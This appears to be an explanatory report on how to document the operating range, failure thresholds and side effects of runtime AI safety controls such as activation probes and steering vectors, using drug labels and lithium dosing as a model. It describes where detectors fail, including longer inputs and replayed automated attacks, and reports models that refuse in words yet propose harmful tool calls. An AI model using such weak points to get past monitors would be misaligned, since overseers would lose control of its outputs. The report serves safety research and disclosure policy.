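# Documenting the safe operating range of runtime safety controls in deployed AI models

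## Runtime safety controls and what an operating range would state

A runtime safety control is a safeguard that acts while an AI model is answering, without retraining the model. It is also called an inference-time control, because running a trained model is known as inference. Developers use these controls because training alone does not make a model refuse reliably. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for the controls Google DeepMind added to its Gemini models. Each control needs a setting, and a bad one either makes the control useless or degrades the model's ordinary work. A drug label can help doctors choose a dose by describing the therapeutic window, the range of doses or blood levels at which the drug works without unacceptable toxicity, but AI developers have no settled equivalent.

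### How a model answers, and where a control can act

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, each of which changes them. The numbers between layers are the model's activations. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the text. It repeats this process thousands of times for a long answer. The model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, don't change as it generates text.

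A control can act at several points. A developer can scan the request before the model receives it, or add instructions to it. Software can read or change the activations as the model computes them. It can also check the output and cut the answer off partway, or route a flagged request to a different, usually weaker, model, called a fallback. Real systems combine these controls. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a check on the activations, which takes little compute, screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that reads the request and the answer together. Users may be unable to tell that a control has acted on their request, as with the hidden limits on AI development requests in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

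### Detectors and interventions

Most runtime controls belong to one of two families. A detector scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful, and the system acts when the score passes a detection threshold. Some detectors are full language models that process the text. A probe is a far smaller detector that uses activations the main model has already computed, so it adds little computation. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe with about 350,000 parameters that scores every token passing through Reflection AI's Beam model.

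Lowering a detector's threshold catches more harm but also stops more harmless requests. Some systems use two thresholds. In the design that Kramár and colleagues tested, a request goes through if a probe scores it below the lower threshold, counts as harmful if it scores above the upper one, and goes to a language model if it falls in between. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

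An intervention changes what the model does, regardless of the request. The main example is activation steering, which adds a fixed direction, the steering vector, to the activations as the model runs. The steering strength sets how far the vector shifts the activations. Near zero strength, the model behaves as usual. As the strength rises, its behaviour changes, and eventually its text becomes incoherent. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) identifies a flip point, a sweet spot and a collapse point as the strength increases.

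*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with other ways of adapting a model. Fine-tuning rewrites the parameters and is hard to undo. Steering leaves them unchanged, so an operator can restore the original model by switching it off. Prompt modification, which adds or rewrites instructions in the input, is just as reversible, but it has no numerical strength setting. An operator can only word the instruction more firmly or repeat it. Since results depend on phrasing and on the order of any examples, a safe range is much harder to state for a prompt than for a steering vector.

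### What moving a threshold costs

Alfano and colleagues tried their probe on 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques and 750 harmless requests about computer security, at two thresholds. Their percentages work out to these counts:

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 676 | 324 | 15 | 735 |
| Lower | 787 | 213 | 43 | 707 |

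Recall is the share of harmful cases that a classifier catches. The probe's recall was 67.6% at the higher threshold and 78.7% at the lower. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a classifier flags, which was 2.0% (15 of 750) at the higher threshold and 5.7% at the lower. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. At the higher threshold, the probe flagged 691 requests, of which 676 were harmful, so precision was 97.8%. At the lower threshold, it was 94.8%.

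The effect of lowering the threshold depends on the traffic as well as the classifier. In the test set, the lower threshold caught 111 more harmful requests and stopped 28 more harmless ones. But the test set held more harmful requests than harmless ones, and harmful requests are a much smaller share of real traffic. Suppose that one security request in a thousand is harmful (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic). Among a million requests, the lower threshold would still catch 111 more harmful ones, but it would stop about 37,000 more harmless ones, and precision would drop from 3.3% to 1.4%.

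False-positive rates also vary with the kind of harmless request. The probe that flagged 5.7% of harmless security questions flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions at the same setting. A developer who published either rate without naming the population would mislead some readers.

The arithmetic also doesn't determine where to set the threshold. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two rules. One maximises the sum of recall and the share of harmless cases that pass. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful case, so that no known harmful case gets through, however many harmless ones are flagged. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted error in which false alarms on benign traffic counted most. These rules reflect different views about which mistake is worse, and readers can't tell from the threshold alone which view it reflects.

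How many false alarms a detector can acceptably raise also depends on its place in a chain. Anthropic's first-stage check can raise many because a flagged exchange only goes on to a stronger classifier. The whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Users see only these refusals, so the first stage's false-alarm rate could be much higher without anyone outside Anthropic noticing.

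### Operating range, failure threshold and side-effect profile

The operating range of a control is the set of settings and conditions under which tests have shown that it works with acceptable side effects. Safety engineers already reason this way. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes an "envelope-constrained" claim, under which a system counts as safe only inside validated limits and must halt, degrade or hand over to a human outside them. A failure threshold is the setting or condition beyond which the control stops working or does unacceptable damage. The side-effect profile lists the measured changes that the control causes in behaviour it was not meant to change.

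The probe on Beam illustrates a detector's operating range. Alfano and colleagues set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, most of which were long sessions where a model works through a task with software tools. On new sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. Its operating range is therefore that threshold on Beam, for detecting cyber misuse in similar sessions.

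The probe's failure threshold is harder to identify. Detection got worse as sessions grew longer, with no obvious breaking point, but only 29 sessions in that comparison ran past 128,000 tokens. The problem is worse for probes trained only on short inputs, which Kramár and colleagues found generalise badly to long ones. Attacks are another condition to document. When Alfano's team replayed successful attacks from an automated attacker, at least one attack got past the probe for 16 of 88 harmful behaviours. This result is favourable to the probe because the attacker had never faced it and so could not adapt to it.

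The side-effect profile would list the wrongly flagged sessions, broken down by population, and the delay the control adds. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a processor with the model, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring all three things for an intervention. They worked with 67 behaviours, such as concision and refusal, in three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. For each behaviour they could steer, they found the widest span of strengths over which the text did not degenerate. That span is a preliminary operating range, and its ends are failure thresholds. They then sampled answers at five strengths inside the span and used a separate model to score every answer on all 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour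 shifted roughly 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, steering towards initiative shifted 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent shifted 9.

Readable text alone is a weak test. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) also requires the steering to shift the content in the intended direction, and uses the strongest dose that passes both tests. Some controls have no such dose. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) uses the term "therapeutic window" for the range between strengths that are too weak and strengths that make the output collapse. For two of its five traits, no strength redirected the model's behaviour. An empty range would be worth publishing because it would save others from searching for a dose that works.

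### Whether to publish, to whom and in what detail

Voluntary documentation of AI models goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that developers release each model with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, test data and performance across different groups of people. Developers would state which decision thresholds they used and why, ideally with a slider showing performance at other thresholds. They would also list every type of error, because the people who run a surveillance system care about different errors than the people under surveillance. The proposal drew on medicine, where trials that enrolled only men had led to overdosing in women. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish longer documents, called system cards, that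 report a model's tests, risks and safeguards, but Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) complain in *Blueprints of Trust* that these documents follow no common structure.

Should developers publish the operating range, failure threshold and side effects of each runtime control, and if so, to whom and in how much detail?

Documenting a control's safe operating range could help the organisations that deploy it choose sensible settings. This is part of why Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed published error rates for a child-safety classifier. Documentation could also let outsiders check safety claims that they now have to take on trust. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes the same benefit from disclosing how developers stress-test their safeguards.

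But attackers would read the same pages and learn where a control is weak. The numbers can also become outdated, or give false assurance because they never applied to the case in question. For example, *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) found that the same steering vector in the same model had a different dose–response curve in chat than when the model worked as an agent with tools. As an agent, one model reached half the maximum effect at 62% of the dose needed in chat, while another needed about a fifth more. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) formally describes a related problem with detectors. Once a block changes what an agent tries next, error rates from recorded traffic may not predict how the control performs live.

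Some details of a safety control would help attackers more than others if published. An outsider learns very little from a threshold of 0.8 on a private scoring scale, but a statement that recall drops past a certain input length is close to an instruction for evading the control. Failure thresholds are therefore the hardest details to decide whether to publish, because they are what careful deployers and attackers both need most. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose publishing a safeguard's design and evaluation methods, but sharing filter thresholds only through trusted channels. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out tiers of what a developer could give an outside evaluator, from a bare list of safeguards up to precision and recall, intervention thresholds and the classifier's own parameters.

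In September 2024 Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University called for "responsible use" labels for AI systems in health care, modelled on the labels that US regulators require for prescription medicines. Ghassemi told MIT News' *3 Questions* that these would cover approved uses, ingredients and potential side effects. Their label describes the AI system itself, and nobody seems to have proposed one for runtime safety controls. The nearest equivalents are reporting rules for researchers. Ray wants any account of a guardrail to give at least its miss and false-block rates, the population used to calibrate it, and whether its blocks are visible. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) has a checklist for steering studies that includes side effects, both when the steering applies only where it is needed and when it applies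 to everything. Whether a drug label would be a good model for runtime safety controls is an open question that depends partly on how the numbers on drug labels are produced.

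## How drug labels set and state a therapeutic window

The dosing numbers on a drug label come largely from trials in which researchers give different doses to comparable groups of patients and count how many improve and how many have side effects. Plotting the two counts against the dose gives two dose–response curves, one for benefit and one for toxicity. The therapeutic window is the range of doses where the benefit curve is already high and the toxicity curve is still low. For some drugs, the window is a range of blood concentrations instead, because two patients who take the same pill can have very different amounts in their blood. In the United States, a company submits its trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether it may sell the drug.

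### From dose–response curves to a window

The therapeutic index summarizes the two curves as a single ratio, the dose that is toxic to half of patients (or, in animal studies, lethal to half) divided by the dose that works in half. US regulations treat the ratio as narrow if the toxic or lethal figure is less than twice the effective one and safe use requires careful dose adjustment and monitoring. According to FDA's *Setting and Implementing Standards for Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, a small difference in the dose of such a drug can make the treatment fail or cause life-threatening side effects.

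The index doesn't reflect how steep the curves are. A common formula for the share of patients affected at dose d is dⁿ / (dⁿ + Mⁿ), where M is the dose that affects half of them and n sets the steepness. A hypothetical drug that helps half of patients at 10 mg and harms half at 40 mg has an index of 4. If n is 4 for both curves, a 20 mg dose helps 94% of patients and harms 6%. If n is 1 for both, the index is still 4, but the same dose helps only 67% and harms 33%.

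The main international guidance on measuring these curves, called E4, came from a group of regulators and drug companies and is published in full in FDA's *International Conference on Harmonisation; Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration; Guideline; Availability* (1994). A widely used design randomly assigns patients to a placebo or to one of at least two fixed doses. A trial of one dose against placebo can show that the drug works, but it can't show the shape of the curve. If all the doses in a trial turn out to be too high, the benefit curve is flat, but comparison with the placebo group can still show that every dose works.

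Many trials instead raise each patient's dose until the drug works or the side effects become too unpleasant. Many patients get better with time anyway, which can look like a response to the higher dose. The patients who respond worst also end up on the highest doses, which can make those doses look less effective than they are. Companies that relied on this method often chose doses that were too high. Doctors prescribed diuretics for high blood pressure at doses so high that raising them further added side effects, such as low potassium, but no benefit. AZT, the first effective HIV drug, went on sale at a high dose, and later studies found that lower doses worked as well and were far better tolerated. E4 accepts the AZT decision because patients urgently needed a treatment, but discourages the method in less urgent cases. An AI developer who turns a safety control up until users complain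 could also set it too high.

Even a good trial doesn't settle where the therapeutic window lies. It gives the average dose-response curve for a group, and an individual patient's curve usually has a different shape. FDA's guidance also states that no practical trial can precisely identify the smallest effective dose or the largest useful dose. Two regulators could reasonably choose different maximum doses from the same data because they weigh the benefits and harms differently.

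### What each section of the label contains

The current US label format dates from FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006). The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) sets out what belongs in each section and, in most cases, what evidence must support it. These are the main sections:

| Section | Content | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning | The gravest risks, especially of death or serious injury | Ordinarily clinical data, but serious toxicity in animals can be enough |
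| Indications | The conditions the drug treats, and in whom | Substantial evidence, for most drugs from well-controlled studies |
| Dosage | Recommended dose, range, upper limit and any established blood-level window | Dose–response and blood-level studies |
| Contraindications | Situations where the risk clearly outweighs any benefit | Known hazards only, not theoretical ones |
| Warnings and precautions | Significant harms, and how to monitor and respond to them | Reasonable evidence that the drug is the cause |
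| Adverse reactions | Undesirable effects with some sign of a causal link | Trial rates beside placebo rates, with voluntary reports listed separately |
| Interactions | Drugs and foods that interact with the drug, and what to do about them | Observed or predicted interactions |
| Specific populations | Use in pregnancy, breastfeeding, childhood and old age | Human data where available, then animal data |

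A drug company needs much stronger evidence to claim a benefit on a label than to warn of a harm. This makes sense because the company profits from claiming benefits and would often prefer not to warn of harms. AI developers have similar incentives when they describe their own safeguards, but they have no comparable rule about evidence.

The dosage section can give an upper limit either because higher doses bring no further benefit or because nobody has established that they are safe and effective. In the second case, the drug might still work well above the limit. A document about a runtime control should likewise make clear to deployers whether a limit is where the control fails or only where testing stopped.

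The rules also require labels to disclose some gaps. If a drug has no known contraindications, the contraindications section must contain the word "None". If there are no human data on the risk in pregnancy, the label must state that too.

### Lithium as a worked example

Lithium treats bipolar disorder and has a narrow window. The label used by RemedyRepack (2026), a company that repackages other manufacturers' drugs, sets a target concentration in blood serum of 0.8 to 1.2 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L) for acute episodes and 0.8 to 1.0 mEq/L for long-term treatment. Toxic concentrations start at 1.5 mEq/L, a quarter above the top of the acute range. If 0.8 is the lowest effective level, the ratio of toxic to effective is about 1.9, which is under the regulatory cut-off of 2. An earlier version of the label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* from December 2018, adds that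 patients above 3 mEq/L may progress to seizures, coma and irreversible brain damage. Lithium poisoning has no specific antidote.

An adult starting lithium typically takes 300 mg three times a day. The doctor orders a blood test after three days, adjusts the dose towards the target, and keeps testing regularly until the patient is stable. The target range assumes a sample taken 12 hours after the last dose, when the concentration is relatively steady. With ordinary capsules, the level peaks within three hours of a dose, so an early sample could make a safe dose look dangerous. Under the boxed warning, a clinic should also have prompt and accurate lithium testing available before it starts treatment.

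Many things change the dose a patient needs to reach the target. The kidneys remove lithium, so anything that slows this removal raises the blood level even if the dose stays the same. Ibuprofen, some diuretics and several blood pressure drugs raise the level, while theophylline and sodium bicarbonate lower it. Dehydration and fever raise the risk of toxicity. Patients with mild or moderate kidney impairment should start on a lower dose, and those with severe impairment should avoid the drug. Pregnancy speeds up lithium removal, and delivery can abruptly reverse this, so doctors should reduce or stop the drug two to three days before delivery.

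The window also differs between patients. Older patients and people who are unusually sensitive to lithium can show signs of toxicity at levels inside the normal range, so the label includes an instruction not to rely on blood levels alone.

The evidence on lithium's side effects is limited, even though FDA approved the drug in 1970. The rates on the 2018 label come from an eight-week trial in 81 patients aged 7 to 17, of whom 53 took lithium and 28 took placebo. Nausea or vomiting affected 57% of the lithium group and 29% of the placebo group, and tremor affected 32% and 7%. The placebo figures suggest that lithium caused only about half of the nausea and vomiting in the group that took it. For adults, the label lists many reactions but gives no rates, because the reports were voluntary and came from a population of unknown size. Trials also included too few people over 65 to show whether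 they respond differently from younger patients. Nobody knows how lithium stabilises mood, but doctors can still use a window based on measurement alone. This is encouraging for AI controls whose workings nobody fully understands.

### What gives the label force

A company applying to sell a drug must submit its proposed label with the application, under *Requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug* in the eCFR, the current online version of the rules. The label can't be promotional, false or misleading, and the company must update it when new information makes it inaccurate. Federal law treats a drug with a false or misleading label as "misbranded" and prohibits its sale. The company must add a warning about a significant hazard once it has reasonable evidence that the drug causes it, even without proof. To help gather that evidence, the label gives contact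 details for reporting suspected reactions to the manufacturer or FDA.

Companies can also face lawsuits over inadequate warnings. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court upheld damages for a musician who lost part of an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. It ruled that the FDA's approval of the label didn't protect the manufacturer, which could have strengthened the warning itself. Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the court protected generic manufacturers because they must copy the brand-name label and so couldn't have strengthened the warning themselves.

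Lithium's label gained at least one warning because of evidence that emerged after approval. The warning concerns Brugada syndrome, a heart disorder that can cause sudden death. Cardiologists first described the syndrome in 1992, so the original label can't have mentioned it. Reports from ordinary practice later suggested that lithium could unmask the syndrome in people who already had it. The warning is to avoid lithium in patients with known or suspected Brugada syndrome, even though the label describes the association only as "possible".

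Later evidence can also make a risk look smaller. Early voluntary reports to birth registries suggested that taking lithium in early pregnancy increased the risk of heart malformations in the baby. Later studies with comparison groups indicated that any increase was probably small. People who file reports aren't a random sample of users, and the same would be true of people who complain about an AI system's refusals.

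The revision history is one of the weaker parts of a drug label. The 2018 lithium label lists the sections that changed in October and December of that year, but not what changed or why. Each entry must stay for at least a year, then disappears at the next printing, so anyone who wants the full history has to compare old versions. Readers can still tell how old the label is and which sections changed recently. An AI developer who voluntarily publishes a control's range has none of these drug-law duties, though AI disclosure laws impose some of their own.

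### How far the comparison holds

A 300 mg lithium carbonate capsule contains the same active substance whoever packages it, so RemedyRepack can use the established window without running its own trial. Runtime controls are harder to transfer because developers fit steering vectors and probes to one model's activations, and a new version of the model can make them unreliable. Copies of a single version can be identical, which makes them more uniform than any drug, so the variation comes from how people use them, as in Pinto's comparison of chat and agent work. Doctors face a similar problem with kidney function and interacting drugs, so labels list the conditions that matter. A published range for a control could do the same, but it would have to specify the model version and expire when the model changed.

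The comparison with drug labels is weaker where someone wants the control to fail. Patients rarely try to defeat their medicine, though labels do cover some related problems: they have a heading for drug abuse, and an antibiotic's label must name any test needed to check that the drug works on the patient's infection. Unlike a drug's success rate, which doesn't fall when a company publishes it, a detector's recall depends on how hard attackers try and may fall once they learn its weak points. Developers should therefore report which attacks they tested, and when, alongside any recall figure.

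False-positive rates measured in testing are more reliable. People with harmless requests aren't trying to trigger the detector, so a test on harmless traffic can predict how often it will block them, provided the real traffic is similar.

AI mostly lacks agreed measures of toxicity. Any competent laboratory can measure lithium in mEq/L, and doctors agree on what counts as a seizure. Steering strength, the nearest equivalent of a dose, has no common unit across models, and there is no standard list of side effects. A team using a different list from Ong and colleagues would have found a different side-effect profile. For detectors, recall and false-positive rates do have standard definitions, although developers still choose their own test populations.

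AI developers can measure dose–response curves much more easily than drug companies can. E4 describes crossover trials, in which each patient takes several doses in turn. These trials can reveal individual patients' dose–response curves, but one dose may still be acting when the next begins, and some patients drop out. A model that starts each conversation afresh has neither problem. A developer can run the same 10,000 prompts with the control off, as the placebo, and then at 20 different strengths to get a curve for every kind of request. If a system stacks several controls, the developer can adapt the factorial trial, which tests combinations of doses of two drugs. Difficulty of measurement is therefore rarely a good reason for a developer not to publish a side-effect curve for ordinary use.

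### A checklist for runtime controls

Six fields from drug labels carry over to runtime controls. The lithium entries give an idea of how specific each should be:

| Field | Lithium | Runtime control |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Bipolar I disorder, from age 7 | Target harm or behaviour, model version and type of use |
| Range | 0.8–1.2 mEq/L in acute episodes, 12 hours after a dose | Tested thresholds or strengths, and how the developer measured them |
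| Failure threshold | Toxic from 1.5 mEq/L | Settings, input lengths or attacks at which the control fails, kept separate from those nobody has tested |
| Side effects | Tremor in 32% of young patients, against 7% on placebo | Wrongful blocks, delays and changed behaviour, with the control on and off |
| Affected groups | Older patients, pregnant patients and people with kidney impairment | Users and tasks with higher error rates or worse side effects |
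| Revision history | Sections changed, with month and year | Date, content and reason for each change to the control, model or test results |

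## Activation steering: usable strengths and side effects

Experiments on activation steering support publishing a range of usable strengths, but only with the prompts, model and tests used to determine it. Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, although steering has also been used commercially, in Claude Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development requests.

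### How a steering vector shifts a model

At a chosen layer, the software replaces each activation h with a shifted one:

h ← h + αv

Activation steering adds αv to a layer's activation h, where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The vectors h and v are lists of the same length, often thousands of numbers. Later layers then work from the shifted activation. A negative α pushes the model in the opposite direction.

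To build v, researchers usually collect two sets of prompts, one that shows the behaviour they want and one that doesn't. They run both sets through the model, record the activations at the chosen layer, average each set and subtract:

v = (average activation on the first set) − (average activation on the second set)

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give the example of a "code safety" vector built from safe and malicious requests. For each concept in their experiments, such as joy, they used two sets of 500 passages. A language model wrote the first set to express the concept. The second set either expressed the opposite or consisted of passages that the model being steered had generated from an empty prompt.

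The subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common but keeps every difference between them, including unintended ones. If the joyful passages are also more informal, steering towards joy may make the text more informal too.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 1) for the first set and (3, 2) for the second. Then v is (2, −1). A strength of 1 moves an activation of (3, 2) to (5, 1), the first set's average. A strength of 2 moves it to (7, 0), which is as far past that average as the activation started short of it. The text gets worse there, perhaps because the model rarely produces such activations on its own.

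A strength of 1 is a natural unit only if researchers leave the vector's length unchanged, and many rescale it. Taimeskhanov's team plotted strengths up to 200, and up to 2,000 for a rescaled vector, while Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, stopped at 5. A published strength therefore needs to be accompanied by the vector's length or the scaling rule.

### Why there is a usable middle range

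Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out mathematically what happens as α grows. They used a heavily simplified language model, in which the effect of steering has a neat form. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after prompts in the first set minus its average log-probability after prompts in the second. M is high for tokens that are typical of the target concept. Steering multiplies each token's original probability p(z) by e^(αM(z)) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

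p_α(z) = p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·e^(αM(z′))

A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Raising α shifts weight towards tokens with a high M, so this average keeps climbing. Once it passes a token's M, that token starts to lose probability, and this eventually happens to almost every token. Most tokens therefore gain probability at first and then lose it. The exceptions are the tokens with the very highest M, which keep gaining, and those with the very lowest, which lose probability from the start.

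Suppose an operator steers a model towards joy, and the model has four possible next words after a prompt about furniture: "happy", "ecstatic", "fine" and "table". "Happy" and "ecstatic" are the target words, and "ecstatic" is more typical of joyful text. "Table" is typical of text about furniture, and "fine" is equally likely in both kinds of text.

| Strength | "table" | "fine" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
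|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 35% | 21% | 4% |
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 36% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 18% | 43% | 32% |
| 2 | 2% | 8% | 38% | 52% |
| 3 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 82% |

The probability of "fine" peaks at a strength of about 0.5, and that of "happy" at about 1.5. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their model, off-target tokens always peak before target tokens. This leaves a middle range of strengths in which target words become more likely, unrelated words become less likely, and the model still has several words to choose from. At a strength of 3, it picks "ecstatic" four times out of five, and a real model that did this would soon repeat itself.

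The peaks also move with the prompt. Suppose the same operator steers a prompt that is already joyful, whose unsteered probabilities match the row for strength 1. Steering moves that prompt down the table from there, so "happy" peaks at a strength of about 0.5 instead of 1.5. A strength of 2 leaves the furniture prompt with some variety but takes the joyful prompt to the bottom row. No single strength is best for both, so any strength a developer publishes is a compromise across some set of prompts.

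The theory also describes how steering damages the model's general ability to predict text. Near zero, the damage grows with the square of the strength, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the damage. Steering always does some damage on average, but weak steering does very little. At very high strengths the damage levels off, because the steering vector dominates the activation and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

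These results may not carry over to real models, because the simplified model has no attention and no stack of layers. It stores one activation for each context and converts it to probabilities in a single linear step. Each token belongs to exactly one concept, each context contains tokens from only one concept, and the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues concede that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match a fixed set of words.

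They then tested the predictions on eleven real language models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, using twelve concepts that included joy, evil, lying and medicine. The rise and fall appeared across models and concepts. However, they plotted only tokens that were among the eight most likely at a very high strength, not a random sample of the vocabulary. Damage to text prediction, measured on a million tokens of web text, also followed the predicted curve. The predictions were least accurate for how often whole answers expressed the concept. The theory implies a smooth S-shaped rise, which they found "more often true than false". The curves were messier for early layers and for difficult concepts such as lying.

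The theory gives good reason to expect a usable middle range of strengths, but it can't be used to calculate the limits of that range. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength before the text clearly degenerates. They then suggest choosing, from the strengths below it, the one with the most effect that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit.

Researchers had noticed the middle range before this explanation existed. In 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tried to reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet by steering "features", interpretable directions extracted from a model's activations. They described a "sweet spot" of moderate strengths that changed the model's answers with little loss of ability. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) cites the same study as evidence that this kind of steering can degrade a model's capabilities.

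### Setting a range by rule

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, chose their steering strengths by a written rule. They studied six open-weight models that can call software tools, for example to query records or process job applications. Such a model can refuse a harmful request in words and still propose the tool call that carries it out. In one scenario, a user asks the model to exclude trainee candidates who went to public school or live in low-income neighbourhoods. The researchers counted any valid call that applied this filter as unsafe, whatever the accompanying text said. They recorded the calls without running them.

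The team's steering vector points towards unsafe calls, so positive strengths make those calls more common. Only negative strengths, which make them rarer, would work as a safety control. The team used positive strengths to check that the direction drives the behaviour. They defined a strength of 1 as a shift equal to the normal spread of activations along a reference direction in each model, which makes strengths easier to compare between models.

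They tried strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 in each direction, on 17 scenarios that they had set aside for the purpose. The rule has three steps:

1. Reject a strength if accuracy on legitimate tasks that need a tool falls by more than 5 percentage points, or if any of four quality failures rises by more than 5 points. These failures are malformed output, truncated output, calls that are invalid or name unknown tools, and text with excessive repetition or unprintable characters.
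2. Among the remaining strengths, find the one that most changes the number of valid calls that would alter something, such as a record or a setting.
3. Choose the smallest strength whose effect is within one standard error of that best result. If no strength helps, record zero.

This is a good model for a published range because it fits in a paragraph, sets the acceptable damage in advance, and favours the lowest steering strength that works. Readers who think 5 points is too much damage can object to that specific threshold.

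The first step is a fairly coarse filter because its accuracy check used only 86 tasks. A strength could pass with a net four extra failures, but not five. Bonás and colleagues later checked the chosen strengths on 914 other tasks, where accuracy changed by between −2.8 and +1.2 points, so none of them broke the limit.

The final safety test used 40 other scenarios, each in five languages with four samples, for 800 responses per setting. These are the results for the safe direction:

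| Model | Chosen strength | Unsafe calls, unsteered | Unsafe calls, steered | Accuracy on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | −0.25 | 20.6% | 14.6% | −0.4 points |
| Ministral-3-14B | −1 | 18.6% | 10.9% | −0.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4 | 69.5% | 42.8% | −2.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −4 | 48.4% | 13.0% | No change |
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 2.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 1.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

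The chosen strengths differ by a factor of 16, even with the same unit and the same rule for choosing them. Steering also failed to stop many unsafe calls. In Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen strength stopped fewer than half of them, so a developer who published the strength of −4 without the remaining unsafe-call rate of 42.8% would falsely reassure deployers.

In the unsafe direction, the rule selected +8 for both Qwen models, the highest strength tested. Since the rule favours the smallest adequate strength, the effect was probably still growing at that point. The experiment therefore didn't find Qwen's failure threshold.

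### What zero unsafe events can show

In the safe direction, the rule chose no strength for Qwen because there were no counted calls to reduce. Across 340 unsteered trials on the 17 scenarios, neither Qwen model proposed any calls of the kind the rule counts. The recorded strength of zero therefore doesn't mean that steering fails on Qwen or that Qwen needs no control.

Seeing no events in a test also doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no events in 340 trials is (1 − p)^340, which is 5% when p is about 0.88%. By the rule of three, the upper 95% limit on the rate after n trials with no events is about 3/n, which here is 3/340, or about 0.9%. A model that misbehaves on one request in 113 could therefore show no misbehavior in this test.

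The upper limit of 0.9% is too low because the trials weren't independent. The 17 scenarios fall into 12 families of related requests, and each scenario was run 20 times, with four samples in each of five languages. A model that declines a request in English will often decline its Spanish translation too. If all the trials in a family had the same outcome, the test would amount to only 12 independent trials, and the upper limit would be 22%. The correct limit is presumably between these two figures.

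In the final test, the unsteered Qwen3.5-9B made unsafe calls in 19 of 800 responses, or 2.4%, and Qwen3.5-27B did so in 8. The final test used different scenarios and a different endpoint from the first, so the higher count doesn't show that the model got worse. The first test counted any valid call that would change something, while the final test counted only calls that a grader found to advance the harmful request. Because the final endpoint was, if anything, narrower, the scenarios probably explain most of the difference. An upper limit on the unsafe-call rate from one set of prompts can therefore be badly wrong for another.

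The entry for Qwen would be "not determined", with the number of trials, scenarios and families beside it. This differs from the result for some traits in earlier steering work, where researchers searched for a working dose and found none. Finding a dose for Qwen would require scenarios in which it misbehaves more often.

### Effects on behaviour that nobody targeted

PRISM's quality checks can catch broken output and lost skill with tools, but not a steered model becoming more flattering or shifting its politics. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) looked for changes like these in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The study applied five steering methods to one target at a time: making the model answer harmful requests, reducing one of two kinds of hallucination, or reducing one of two kinds of bias. It also measured the effects of each on the other behaviors, using 17 datasets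 in all.

They summarised the side effects as "entanglement", the square root of the average squared change across the datasets outside the target area. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling each other out. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the plain average change is zero but the entanglement is 10.

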